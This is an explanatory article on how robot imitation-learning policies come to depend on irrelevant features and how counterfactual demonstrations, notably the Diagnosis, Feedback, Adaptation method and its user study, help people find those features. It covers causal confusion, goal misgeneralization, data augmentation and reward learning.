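# How people identify the features a robot policy wrongly relies on

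## How a robot policy comes to depend on the wrong feature

Many robots learn tasks from examples. A person performs a task several times, often by steering the robot's arm, and a computer fits a policy to the recordings. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. A feature is any describable property of the scene or the motion, such as an object's colour or the gripper's distance to a laptop. The policy can come to depend on features that are irrelevant to the task. For example, a policy that depends on a mug's colour fails when someone puts out a mug of another colour.

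A feature is task-relevant if it should change what the robot does, given what the person wants, and task-irrelevant if it should not. It is often unclear from the recordings alone which features are relevant, so several research groups have asked the people who teach or use the robot to compare a failed run with a successful one, describe the task in words, mark objects, answer the robot's questions or rank videos.

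### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning means training a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, give its usual objective, which they credit to Pomerleau's work of 1988. Written as an average over N recorded moments, it is a squared error:

$$L(\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\psi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

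Here $s_i$ is what the robot observed at moment $i$, $a_i$ is the action the person took, and $\pi_\psi(s_i)$ is the action the policy would take with its current parameters $\psi$. Training adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the average. Some newer policies use a different measure of fit, but they also learn from pairs of observations and actions.

The training loss does not account for the person's reasons for their actions. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a person teaching a robot to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The recordings fit a policy that reaches for the cup and a policy that moves to a spot beside the bowl equally well. When the researchers applied existing methods to this task, they found that a robot could learn to rely on the bowl and then fail to make coffee once the bowl was gone.

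### Ten demonstrations with a red mug

Suppose a person gives ten demonstrations of reaching for a red mug on the left of a table. Each action is recorded as −1 for a reach to the left or +1 for a reach to the right, so all ten are −1. The rules "go left", "go to the red thing" and "go to the mug" each produce −1 all ten times. Each rule therefore has a squared error of zero, and further training on these recordings will not favour one over another.

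New scenes separate the rules:

| Rule | Ten demonstrations | Red bowl left, blue mug right | Blue mug left, red bowl right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | mug | bowl | mug |
| Go to the red thing | mug | bowl | bowl |
| Go to the mug | mug | mug | mug |

If the person wants the mug and the blue mug is on the right, reaching for the bowl gives a squared error of (−1 − 1)² = 4. Someone watching this failure cannot tell whether position or colour caused it, because both wrong rules lead to the bowl. Telling the rules apart requires the scene with the objects swapped, where "go left" reaches the mug and looks like a success.

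A trained policy may combine these rules instead of following just one. For example, a very simple policy might add up three inputs, each multiplied by its own weight: a constant −1, the side the red thing is on, and the side the mug is on, with −1 for left and +1 for right. In every demonstration all three inputs equal −1, so any three weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. Standard training that starts from zero weights gives each input a weight of one third. If the red bowl is then on the left and the blue mug on the right, the output is −1/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, a weak pull towards the bowl. The mug's position influences the policy, but not enough to outweigh the other two inputs.

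Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random starting values. Those tendencies can be strong. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by trial and error to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 counted trials.

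### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. The blue mug on the right is a small example. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) separates changes in the scene, such as a new colour or a new distracting object, from changes in what the person wants. As an example of the second kind, a factory may have trained a robot to fetch apples when the owner would be happy with any fruit.

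The usual check in machine learning is unlikely to reveal this problem. Engineers train the policy on some of the demonstrations and measure its error on the rest. If the red mug was also on the left in the held-out demonstrations, all three rules pass the check.

### Causal confusion

In the mug example, the misleading features came from the way someone laid the table, but they can also come from the demonstrator's own actions. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain this with two hypothetical driving networks of identical design. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the network that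 receives images of it brakes only when the light is on. Because the light is an effect of braking, a network that waits for it won't start braking.

Causal confusion is a learner's reliance on something that accompanied the demonstrator's actions but did not cause them. (Much of the 2019 text uses the term "causal misidentification".) Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe its symptom as low error on recorded data but poor performance once the policy acts on its own. This happens because, during a demonstration, the person's last action affects what the camera sees now and tends to resemble their next action, so traces of the last action predict the next one. Once the policy is in control, those traces come from its own choices, and the correlation no longer holds.

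de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one set of policies an extra input, the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong the policy with the extra input made smaller errors on held-out demonstrations and still earned lower rewards in play.

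They also reproduced results from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, set in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). It drove worse:

| Policy | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
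| Without history | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the distance and intervention figures are stronger evidence. The comparison is also indirect, since it does not show exactly which input misled the policy.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy assumes that an unknown subset of the $n$ input features causes the expert's actions, which gives $2^n$ possible subsets. They trained one network to act under any subset by switching inputs on and off at random. They then searched for the right subset, either by running the policy and recording its total reward or by asking an expert what to do in selected states. Running the policy recovered most of the lost performance on the two control tasks within tens of trials. Asking the expert also helped there but did not work on the Atari games. An algorithm infers which features matter from the expert's actions, without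 asking the expert directly. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were artificial, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) makes the same point about the nuisance input they had deliberately added.

Later work has narrowed the claim that extra input makes policies worse. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared how well the previous action predicts the next one in robot policies and in human demonstrators. Older policies, which predict one action directly, repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random guess in steps, made too little use of their past actions, but they still got worse when given a longer history.

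Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that two training choices prevent outright failure: predicting long stretches of future actions at once, and training the image-processing part of the network on the full history. A large gap remained. On a task where a robot must enter a seven-digit code, they tried to close the gap by also training the network to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which is exactly the information the task requires. During the policy's own runs, its accuracy on that count fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot can encounter. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), long-history policies matched short-history ones under suitable settings when demonstrations were scarce, so harm from extra input, though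 common, is avoidable.

A clearer case comes from *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained π0, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions), to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. When the policy also received the arm's position as an input, the robot succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at that height, but in none of 30 at either 72 cm or 90 cm. With the same camera but no position input, it succeeded in 30 of 30 at 72 cm and 17 of 30 at 90 cm. When the researchers kept the position input but manually shifted its reading to match the new table height, the robot succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at both 72 cm and 90 cm, which is good evidence that this input caused the failures.

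Large training sets have not removed the problem. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million robot recordings. In simulation, all three policies consistently went to pick up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel. Both tasks occur in the collection, but they come from different laboratories' recordings, so a policy can use the look of the scene instead of the instruction to choose the task. The researchers also trained π0 further on a real arm, with one object filmed from one viewpoint and another object from a second viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the success rate was 0.2, and the robot often carried out the task it had been trained to do from that viewpoint. *CofactVLA* (2026) likewise describes such models following prominent objects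 and familiar layouts instead of the written instruction.

### When a failure shows a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the standard example, from Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

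Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the system still has the abilities the intended task needs in the new setting, and its behaviour fits some other goal but not the intended one. This excludes systems that break down or act at random. In one of their cases, an agent has learned to visit coloured spheres by following a guide. When the guide visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still follows it skilfully and loses reward at each wrong sphere, which counts as goal misgeneralization. If the agent's view is turned upside down instead, it gets stuck near one edge of the map, which does not count.

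A robot that merely crashes when the mug changes has therefore not shown goal misgeneralization, because it may have failed to locate the mug or plan a grasp. A robot that crosses the table and cleanly lifts the red bowl is a much better candidate, provided it could also have picked up the blue mug. Causal confusion does not require this competence, since the term describes what a policy relies on, whether the resulting behaviour is skilful or chaotic.

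### Relevance depends on the person

Calling a feature wrong assumes that someone has settled what the task is. Peng and colleagues (2023) imagine a robot that has practised in a factory with ceramic and metal mugs. At home its owner says "get my mug", but the mug is made of glass, and the robot crashes. If the owner wants all mugs handled alike, the material is irrelevant, and the robot can reuse what it does with ceramic ones. But the owner may consider the glass object a cup, not a mug, in which case the material matters and the robot should leave the object where it is. The scene and the words are the same in both cases, so better vision would not show which one the owner means, and their method involves asking the owner. Some researchers use the term "representation misalignment" for a mismatch between the features a robot uses and those the person cares about.

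### Why varying everything is no cure

Data augmentation creates extra training examples by altering existing ones in ways that should not change the correct action. An engineer can take the ten recordings of the red mug, recolour the mug blue, green and white, and keep the recorded movements. The rule "go to the red thing" then no longer fits all the examples, and the person doesn't have to give any more demonstrations.

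This works only if changing the feature leaves the correct action the same. Suppose two mugs stand on the table, a red one that belongs to the person and a blue one that belongs to a housemate. The person demonstrates both arrangements and always reaches for the red mug. An engineer who considers colour irrelevant adds a copy of each recording with the colours swapped and the action unchanged. Every arrangement now appears in the training set with both labels, −1 and +1. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, zero, which sends the gripper between the two mugs. Colour was the only feature that identified the correct mug, and the recolouring removed its link to the action. Dai and colleagues warn of the same problem when people want a robot to use objects of a specific colour or to attend to something in the background.

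The number of possible variations is also an obstacle. A simulator used in 2023 and 2024 studies by Peng and colleagues offers 29 object types and 81 colours or textures. That allows 2,349 combinations for a single object and about 5.5 million for a pair, not counting changes in camera position.

Adding variation to the training data can also create a shortcut. Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated training set from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. The model they tested then failed on every new combination of task and viewpoint, because it could identify the task from the viewpoint alone. The extra viewpoints would have had to vary independently of the tasks to prevent this.

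Targeted variation works much better. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their coin-collecting agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints to their real-robot data, and success on the swapped pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and one pulling motion had mostly occurred with a white background. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations responsible for the failures, and success rose from 44% to 84% after the data was rebalanced. Software can therefore sometimes find a misleading correlation without a person's help, although Cupid relied on records of success and failure, and someone first had to decide what counted as success.

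### Rewards as weighted features

A robot can also learn what a person wants from their choices. This approach uses a reward function, a numerical score of behaviour that the robot tries to make as high as possible. A common form adds up features, each with its own weight:

$$R(\tau) = w_1\phi_1(\tau) + w_2\phi_2(\tau) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\tau)$$

A trajectory $\tau$ is one complete run of the robot. Each $\phi_j(\tau)$ measures a feature of that run, and each weight $w_j$ gives that feature's importance. For a robot that carries coffee, $\phi_1$ might be the average distance to a laptop and $\phi_2$ the tilt of the cup. A person who worries about spills would put a positive weight on distance and a negative weight on tilt. A weight of zero means the feature doesn't matter to that person.

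To infer the weights, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people are noisily rational: they pick better trajectories with exponentially higher probability, and sometimes err. Langosco and colleagues, who credit the model to Ziebart and colleagues (2008), write it as $P(\tau) \propto \exp(R(\tau))$. For a choice between two trajectories A and B this becomes

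$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R(A) - R(B)))}$$

If the rewards are equal, the person picks each option half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95% of the time. Many versions multiply the rewards by a constant, which is large for a careful chooser and near zero for one who chooses almost at random. The robot starts with a range of plausible weights and gives more probability to those that make the person's choices more likely.

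The ten demonstrations fail to separate the features here too. Suppose the features are "left", "red" and "mug", each equal to 1 when the robot reaches an object with that property, and the alternative in every demonstration was to reach for an empty spot worth 0. The probability of the person's choices then depends only on the sum $w_{\text{left}} + w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{mug}}$. Even ten thousand such demonstrations could show that the sum is large, but not how much each weight contributes to it. If the person once chooses a blue mug on the right over a red bowl on the left, the probability of that choice depends on a different quantity, $w_{\text{mug}} - w_{\text{left}} - w_{\text{red}}$, so it begins to separate the weights.

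All of this works only if the list of features includes what the person cares about. If the person also wants the mug's handle turned towards them and the list has no feature for the handle, no choice of weights can represent that preference. The calculation will then attribute the preference to whichever listed features happened to vary with the handle's direction.

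## Counterfactual demonstrations: the Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation method

When a robot fails in someone's home, the owner can see what it did but not which feature of the scene caused the failure. Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation (DFA), Peng and colleagues' 2023 method, shows the owner a counterfactual demonstration, a second run in which the same policy succeeds because something in the scene is different. The owner then says whether the changed feature should matter, and the system uses the answer to make new training data.

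### From a failed run to a new policy

DFA starts with a policy that someone has already trained. It then goes through these steps:

1. The robot runs the policy in a new scene, and the person says whether the run succeeded.
2. If it failed, the person gives one demonstration from the same starting scene.
3. The system edits the starting scene, runs the unchanged policy in each edited version and compares the policy's actions with the person's. It looks for the smallest edit that makes them match.
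4. If it finds one, it shows the person the failed run, the successful run and the edited feature, and asks whether that feature is relevant to the task.
5. If the person says the feature is irrelevant, the system copies the demonstration once for each value the feature can take. It changes the images in each copy and keeps the person's actions.
6. The system fine-tunes the policy (trains it further) on the demonstration and the copies.

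If no edit works, or if the person says the feature is relevant, the system fine-tunes on the single demonstration. The steps repeat as long as the person reports a failure.

The search uses a successful run as its target. The robot cannot produce one in the scene where it fails, so the person has to demonstrate it. The search only needs to run the policy and does not use its parameters or training data.

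Peng and colleagues use "state shift" for a change in the scene and "reward shift" for a change in what the person wants. The search in step 3 produces a candidate state shift, and the person's answer in step 4 shows whether their reward depends on it.

### The fewest edits that work

The search describes a scene using a function $\Phi$, which turns an image into a list of objects and their features. Each entry is a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the value, or all zeros if the object is absent. For example, if the possible materials are ceramic, metal and glass, a glass mug has the entry (0, 0, 1). To change the scene, an editor changes entries in this list, and a generative model draws the corresponding image. The model also receives the original image, so it can keep whatever the list does not describe.

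The search then solves this problem:

$$\min_{\Delta\phi} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}\left[\Phi(s'_0)_i^j \neq \Phi(s_0^{\text{cf}})_i^j\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^h| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every step } t$$

- $\Delta\phi$ is the edit.
- $s'_0$ is the starting scene in which the policy failed, and $s_0^{\text{cf}}$ is the same scene after the edit.
- $i$ counts the objects and $j$ counts the features of each object.
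- $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the two entries differ and 0 if they are the same, so the sum is the number of edited entries.
- $a_t^{\text{cf}}$ is the policy's action at step $t$ in the edited scene, and $a_t^h$ is the person's action at step $t$ in the real one.
- $|\cdot|$ adds up the absolute differences between the components of the two actions.
- $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, the gap that every step must stay below.

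The number of edits depends partly on how someone wrote the list. Removing an object counts as two edits if the list includes both its shape and its colour, but as one if the list includes only colours.

The step-by-step comparison is also sensitive to timing. If a person hesitates for one step before turning, a policy that takes the same route without hesitating will be one step ahead from then on, and the search may reject it. Peng and colleagues mention that measures comparing whole trajectories could replace the step-by-step one.

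### The glass mug, worked through

In the glass-mug example, the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner might blame the mug's material, the coffee table or the mug's location. The owner then demonstrates the task.

Suppose that an action is a forward movement in centimetres, that a run has three steps and that the tolerance is 2. The owner's actions are 10, 10 and 5. With invented numbers, the search might produce:

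| Scene | Edits | Policy's actions | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass mug, as found | 0 | 10, 3, −4 | 9 |
| Mug tinted green | 1 | 10, 4, −4 | 9 |
| Coffee table removed | 1 | 10, 5, 0 | 5 |
| Mug made ceramic | 1 | 10, 9, 4 | 1 |
| Mug ceramic and green | 2 | 10, 10, 5 | 0 |

The search returns the ceramic mug. Making the mug both ceramic and green reproduces the owner's actions exactly, but it requires one more edit, and a closer match has no added benefit once every gap is below 2.

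The owner now watches the robot fetch a ceramic mug and answers a question about material. If any mug will do, material is irrelevant, and the system redraws the demonstration with each material on its list while keeping the actions 10, 10 and 5. But the owner may want only the glass mug. The demonstration can't show which the owner wants, because there was only one mug to pick up. It does show that the owner considers the glass object a mug, since an owner who considered it a cup would not have demonstrated fetching it.

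"I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Peng says in MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*. The copies replace extra demonstrations only for the feature that the system edited. The mug stands in the same place in every copy, so the policy learns nothing from them about mugs elsewhere on the table.

### Counterfactuals for birds and video games

The search adapts an idea from image classification. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) sought to explain why a classifier gave an image one label and not another. They took a picture the classifier labelled Crested Auklet and another it labelled Red Faced Cormorant, then looked for the fewest regions of the auklet picture that they could replace with regions of the cormorant picture to change the label. The method selected the beak. Methods that highlight important regions might also have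 marked the crown and neck, but much of what they mark can be common to both birds.

Goyal and colleagues called this the minimum-edit counterfactual problem. They made the replacements in a grid of features inside the classifier, and even a 16-by-16 grid allows 65,536 single replacements. They therefore used a greedy search. At each step they kept the replacement that most increased the probability of the other label, and they stopped when the label changed. This takes much less computation than trying every combination, but it can miss a smaller set of edits that only work together.

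Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, applied the idea to agents that play video games. Their counterfactual state is a game image changed as little as possible to make the agent choose a different action. They argued that swapping regions would produce screens that break the rules of the game, so they trained a network to generate complete images. The generated images still sometimes broke the rules. One image from *Seaquest* showed two player-controlled submarines, although the game has only one.

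A later experiment gives some evidence that small changes help people more than realistic images do. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained one *Space Invaders* agent normally and hid the player's ship from another. Thirty people watched videos of both agents playing. From the videos alone, 57% picked out the flawed agent and nobody identified what it couldn't see. After seeing 20 generated counterfactuals, 90% picked it out and 60% identified the flaw.

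Another 30 people saw real game images instead. The researchers searched 25 million recorded steps for the nearest images in which the agent acted differently. This group's success at identifying the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%. The real images showed valid game states but could differ from the original in many ways at once. The researchers also used different rules to choose the alternative action for the two groups, so the amount of change may not explain the whole gap.

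Unlike the Atari method, which explains single actions, DFA covers a complete run and targets the behavior the person demonstrated. It also restricts edits to named features, so the person can answer questions about them. In their own user study, Peng and colleagues found that counterfactual demonstrations made people more accurate at identifying what had changed.

### Counting the search in VIMA

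The largest search space in Peng and colleagues' experiments comes from a simulator that *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced to train robots on instructions that mix text and pictures. A robot arm moves objects around a half-metre by one-metre tabletop. In most tasks the arm has a suction cup, and each action specifies where to pick an object up and where to put it down. Programs with access to every object's exact position generate the demonstrations.

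Peng and colleagues used the simulator for one kind of task, putting an object on a goal. Their policy receives an 80-by-80-pixel overhead image and outputs four numbers. A scene can contain four objects: the one to move, the goal and two distractors. Each has one of 29 shapes and one of 81 colours. Most of these "colours" are probably patterns, since *Wonderful Team* (2024) counts 17 plain colours and 65 image textures in the same simulator.

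With all four objects on the table, each can change to 28 other shapes or 80 other colours. That makes 108 possible changes per object and 432 in total.

If no single change works, the search has to try pairs. There are six ways to choose two objects that both change shape, six ways to choose two that both change colour, and 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose one shape and one colour to change:

$$6 \times 28^2 + 6 \times 80^2 + 16 \times 28 \times 80 = 78{,}944$$

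The system has to run the policy for each candidate. At one second per run, the single changes would take about 7 minutes, the pairs about 22 hours and the 7.9 million sets of three changes about three months. These figures exclude changes that add, remove or move an object. Peng and colleagues' simplest test, a navigation task with two objects and four colours, has only six single changes.

### What the system must have in advance

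DFA needs a list of features. Peng and colleagues assume that the designers know which kinds of features can vary, such as colour, but not which values the robot will encounter in use. They claim only that the list covers some of what affects the policy. This is reasonable for tasks such as navigation or moving objects, where an unfamiliar shape or colour is a plausible cause of failure.

The method also needs an editor that can change those features. Editing is easy in a simulator, which already stores the shape and colour of every object. In a cluttered kitchen, the software would have to recognise the objects in camera images and redraw them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult and point to progress in image editing from text instructions. Since then, *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) has used generative editing to add objects to a robot's camera images, with consistent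 lighting and shadows, and then predicted how much the policy's performance would drop.

If the policy takes one action from one image, as in VIMA, a convincing picture of the edited scene is enough to find out what it would do. In a longer run, later images depend on what the arm has done, so finding out what the policy would do at step 20 requires a simulator or some other prediction of how the edited scene would develop.

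Peng and colleagues also gave their search privileged information about the order of the objects, then tried every value by brute force. In VIMA, the search needs at most 108 single changes if it starts with the right object, but up to 432 if it reaches that object last. A robot in someone's home would not have the privileged information, and Peng and colleagues say that the procedure may not be practical.

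They suggest several ways to reduce the search:

- **Rules of thumb.** The system can check whether an object's presence affects the policy before it tries every shape and colour. Peng and colleagues already did this. It should work well for distractors, but it does little for the mug the robot is supposed to fetch, because removing that mug will change almost any policy's behaviour.
- **A learned prior.** A model could learn from earlier tasks which features tend to be responsible and try those first. This moves much of the work from the owner's home to the factory. It helps less with a failure unlike any in the earlier tasks.
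- **Continuous relaxation.** The system could allow partial edits and use gradient descent to improve them gradually. Goyal and colleagues tried this on bird images and got the same solution as their exhaustive search for the best replacement in about 80% of cases. For a robot it would normally require access to the policy's parameters, which DFA otherwise doesn't need, and a way to calculate how a small edit changes the run.

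Once the person has said that several features are irrelevant, the system can combine their values, so the amount of training data from one demonstration grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features. If the colours of two objects don't matter in VIMA, one demonstration can become 81 × 81 = 6,561. The 2023 experiments were all simulations, and MIT EECS reports that the researchers want to test the method on real robots and use generative models to create the data faster.

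### Does a successful edit reveal the cause?

A successful edit shows that changing this feature was enough to make the policy act as the person wanted in this scene, but other edits may have worked too. Suppose a policy cannot pick out a white mug on a white table. Making either the mug blue or the table brown would fix this. Both take one edit, so the optimization problem ranks them equally. If the search stops at its first success, the order of the objects determines which edit the owner sees. The owner would probably call either colour irrelevant, but the copies would vary only one of them.

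Some matches may also be accidental. If each wrong edit in VIMA had a 1% chance of falling within the tolerance, a full search would produce about four false matches among the 432 single changes and about 790 among the pairs. A smaller tolerance reduces this risk but makes the search more likely to reject a good edit over a harmless difference in movement. Peng and colleagues recognise that there may be no unique answer, which is one reason they show both runs to the person. The person can reject an implausible explanation but may not know that the system could have offered a better one.

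The list may also omit the cause. Peng and colleagues tested this case by moving the goal in the navigation task from the bottom right corner to the bottom left when the list contained only colours. The correct result in this case is that no edit works, and the policy gets one new demonstration without copies.

A misleading success is harder to detect. For example, glare from a lamp reflecting off the glass mug might cause the failure. Lighting isn't on the list, but switching to a matt ceramic mug removes the glare, so the search reports the material. The owner truthfully says that material doesn't matter. The robot may then learn to handle this mug under this lamp but still fail when light reflects off something else.

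Even if the search has found the right feature, the copies must still meet the usual condition for data augmentation, that the edit leaves the correct action unchanged. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, write it as an equation:

$$a^*(s^c) = a^*(s^n)$$

Here $s^c$ is the original observation, $s^n$ is the edited one, and $a^*$ is the action an expert would take. The researchers warn that the condition can hold at one moment of a task and fail at the next. For example, a shadow may be irrelevant at one point but show how an object is tilted at another.

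Colour changes in VIMA should satisfy the condition, because a suction cup can lift a red block and a blue block in the same way. A glass mug, however, may need a gentler grip than a metal one. Peng and colleagues allow for this in their example by assuming that the glass mug is similar in size and shape to the ceramic mugs the robot already knows.

The search provides a partial check, because it accepts the ceramic mug only if the policy's actions with it are close to the person's actions with the glass one. If the grips were very different, and the recorded actions included grip force, the actions would not match and the system would not ask about material. But once the owner calls material irrelevant, the system also makes a copy of the demonstration with a metal mug, without testing whether the demonstrated grip suits it.

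The wording of the question makes this problem worse. An owner who wants every mug fetched, whatever it is made of, will naturally say that material doesn't matter. The owner is saying which mugs to fetch, but the system uses the answer to justify moving them all in the same way. DFA also limits an answer to one value or all values, though Peng and colleagues note that someone may accept blue and green but not red.

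D'urso and colleagues apply the condition without asking anyone, by choosing changes they considered harmless, such as different lighting or an extra object, and measuring how much each one altered a policy's actions. In two simulated tasks, their policies succeeded in 96% and 90% of normal runs, but in 30% and 32% on average across 22 altered settings. Fine-tuning on 20 to 30 examples chosen to cover different kinds of unwanted reaction worked substantially better than fine-tuning on the same number of random examples. The averages come from three training runs, and D'urso and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

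Their fine-tuning data also included the original demonstrations. DFA's published algorithm fine-tunes only on the person's new demonstration and its copies, so if a copied grip replaced one that had worked before, nothing in that data would correct the policy.

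## What people could diagnose: the user study of counterfactual demonstrations

DFA relies on the robot's owner to judge which feature caused the failure and whether that feature should matter. Peng and colleagues tested volunteers on both judgements, then estimated how much a correct diagnosis improves the policy.

### Five people without help

In a pilot study, five people each saw five randomly selected tasks from the VIMA simulator, without any counterfactuals, and chose the features they thought were relevant. An answer counted as correct if it gave the true relevant features. None of the participants did better than chance.

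Two of them chose too many features. In the task "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", only the shapes of the two objects matter. These participants also chose the colours, because they weren't sure how colour would affect the robot. The other three chose too few. In "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", the goal's shape and colour both matter, but they chose only the colour. They saw a pan and did not consider that the goal could have been some other object.

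These mistakes would have different effects in DFA. If the owner leaves out the goal's shape, the system will make copies in which the goal is a blue bowl or a blue flower, and the robot will learn to put things on anything blue. If the owner includes colour unnecessarily, the system won't vary it, so the robot may fail with a flower of a new colour and need another demonstration.

The pilot is too small to support strong conclusions about accuracy. Two objects, each with a shape and a colour, allow 16 possible lists of features, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Someone who guessed on all five tasks would get at least one right 28% of the time, so a single correct answer would not distinguish a participant from someone guessing.

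The pilot also mixes two questions. Peng and colleagues introduce it as a test of whether people can identify why a policy fails, but participants chose the features they thought the task required. Someone who lists the flower's colour is wrong about the task, but the policy could well depend on colour, so they may still be right about the policy.

### Twenty people and three simulators

For the main study, 20 people aged 18 to 35 came to a lab at MIT. About a quarter said they had a technical background, and 10% had worked with machine learning. The participants saw the simple navigation task and tasks from VIMA and Minigrid. Minigrid is a grid world in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and goes to a goal.

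In each simulator, the researchers trained a policy on one task and then changed something. They used five kinds of change, shown here with examples from the navigation task:

| What changed | Version where it is irrelevant | Version where it is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| The goal's colour | "Go to any goal" | "Go to the yellow goal" |
| A distractor appeared | It is out of the way | It is in the way |
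| The goal moved to another corner | None | Always relevant |

Each person did one task per row in the navigation simulator and in Minigrid, and two per row in VIMA. That makes 12 tasks per person and 240 responses in total.

Participants first watched the failed run. They named the features they thought had caused the failure and said whether those features should matter, given the instruction. They could answer "none" if they thought the cause was not on the list. They then watched the counterfactual demonstration and answered the same questions again.

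People identified the changed feature significantly more often with the counterfactual (p < .001 in each simulator). The improvement was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most shapes and colours. *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment* (Peng, 2023) reports the same finding, but it is a master's thesis about the same framework, so it is not independent confirmation.

Peng and colleagues show the accuracies only in a chart, but the test result implies that the difference was large. If each condition had 60 answers in the navigation task and the two accuracies averaged 50%, they would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to reach p < .001.

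A counterfactual makes the question much easier. Someone who sees an agent miss a yellow goal can't tell that it trained only with red ones. The counterfactual shows the same scene with a red goal, so the participant only has to spot the difference. "Humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning," Peng says in MIT EECS's article. The study supports this for correct counterfactuals. Peng and colleagues do not report showing people a misleading one, such as an edit that matched the demonstration by accident, so it is unclear whether people would notice.

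Some of the correct answers may have been easy to guess. In a third of the tasks, the goal had moved, there was no counterfactual to show, and the correct answer was "none". Participants had already seen an example of each kind of change, and the missing video may have given the answer away.

The scoring was also lenient for changed objects. As Peng and colleagues describe it, an answer was correct if it included the right object and the right feature, even if it included others. Someone who listed everything would have been marked correct, although such long lists counted as mistakes in the pilot.

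### The same people answered twice

Peng and colleagues call the experiment "between-subject", which normally means that different people take part in each condition. However, the procedure they describe has each person answer without the counterfactual and then again with it. The reported total of 240 responses doesn't show which design they used. If 20 people answered 12 tasks twice, there should be 480 answers, but the 240 may count each pair as one response.

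If everyone did answer twice, participants had other advantages the second time besides the counterfactual. They had spent longer on the task, and being asked again may have suggested that their first answer was wrong. The study had no group that answered twice without a counterfactual.

The *Space Invaders* experiment by Olson and colleagues gives some reason to think that a second attempt isn't enough. It used the same order, and participants who saw real game images instead of generated counterfactuals succeeded less often the second time, though the drop wasn't statistically significant. But the task was different, and some of the real images confused people, which could have hidden a benefit from practice.

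The statistical test is another weakness. Peng and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be similar. Differences in general ability largely cancel out when the same people take part in both conditions, but the test could still exaggerate the result if counterfactuals helped a few people a lot and the others very little. McNemar's test would suit paired answers better because it compares how many changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong, although it also treats the pairs as independent.

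An oracle that always demonstrates the desired behaviour supplied the demonstrations for the search, instead of the participants. At home, the search would have to work from the owner's less regular movements. The study therefore measured how well people interpret counterfactuals found under favourable conditions.

### When the feature should matter

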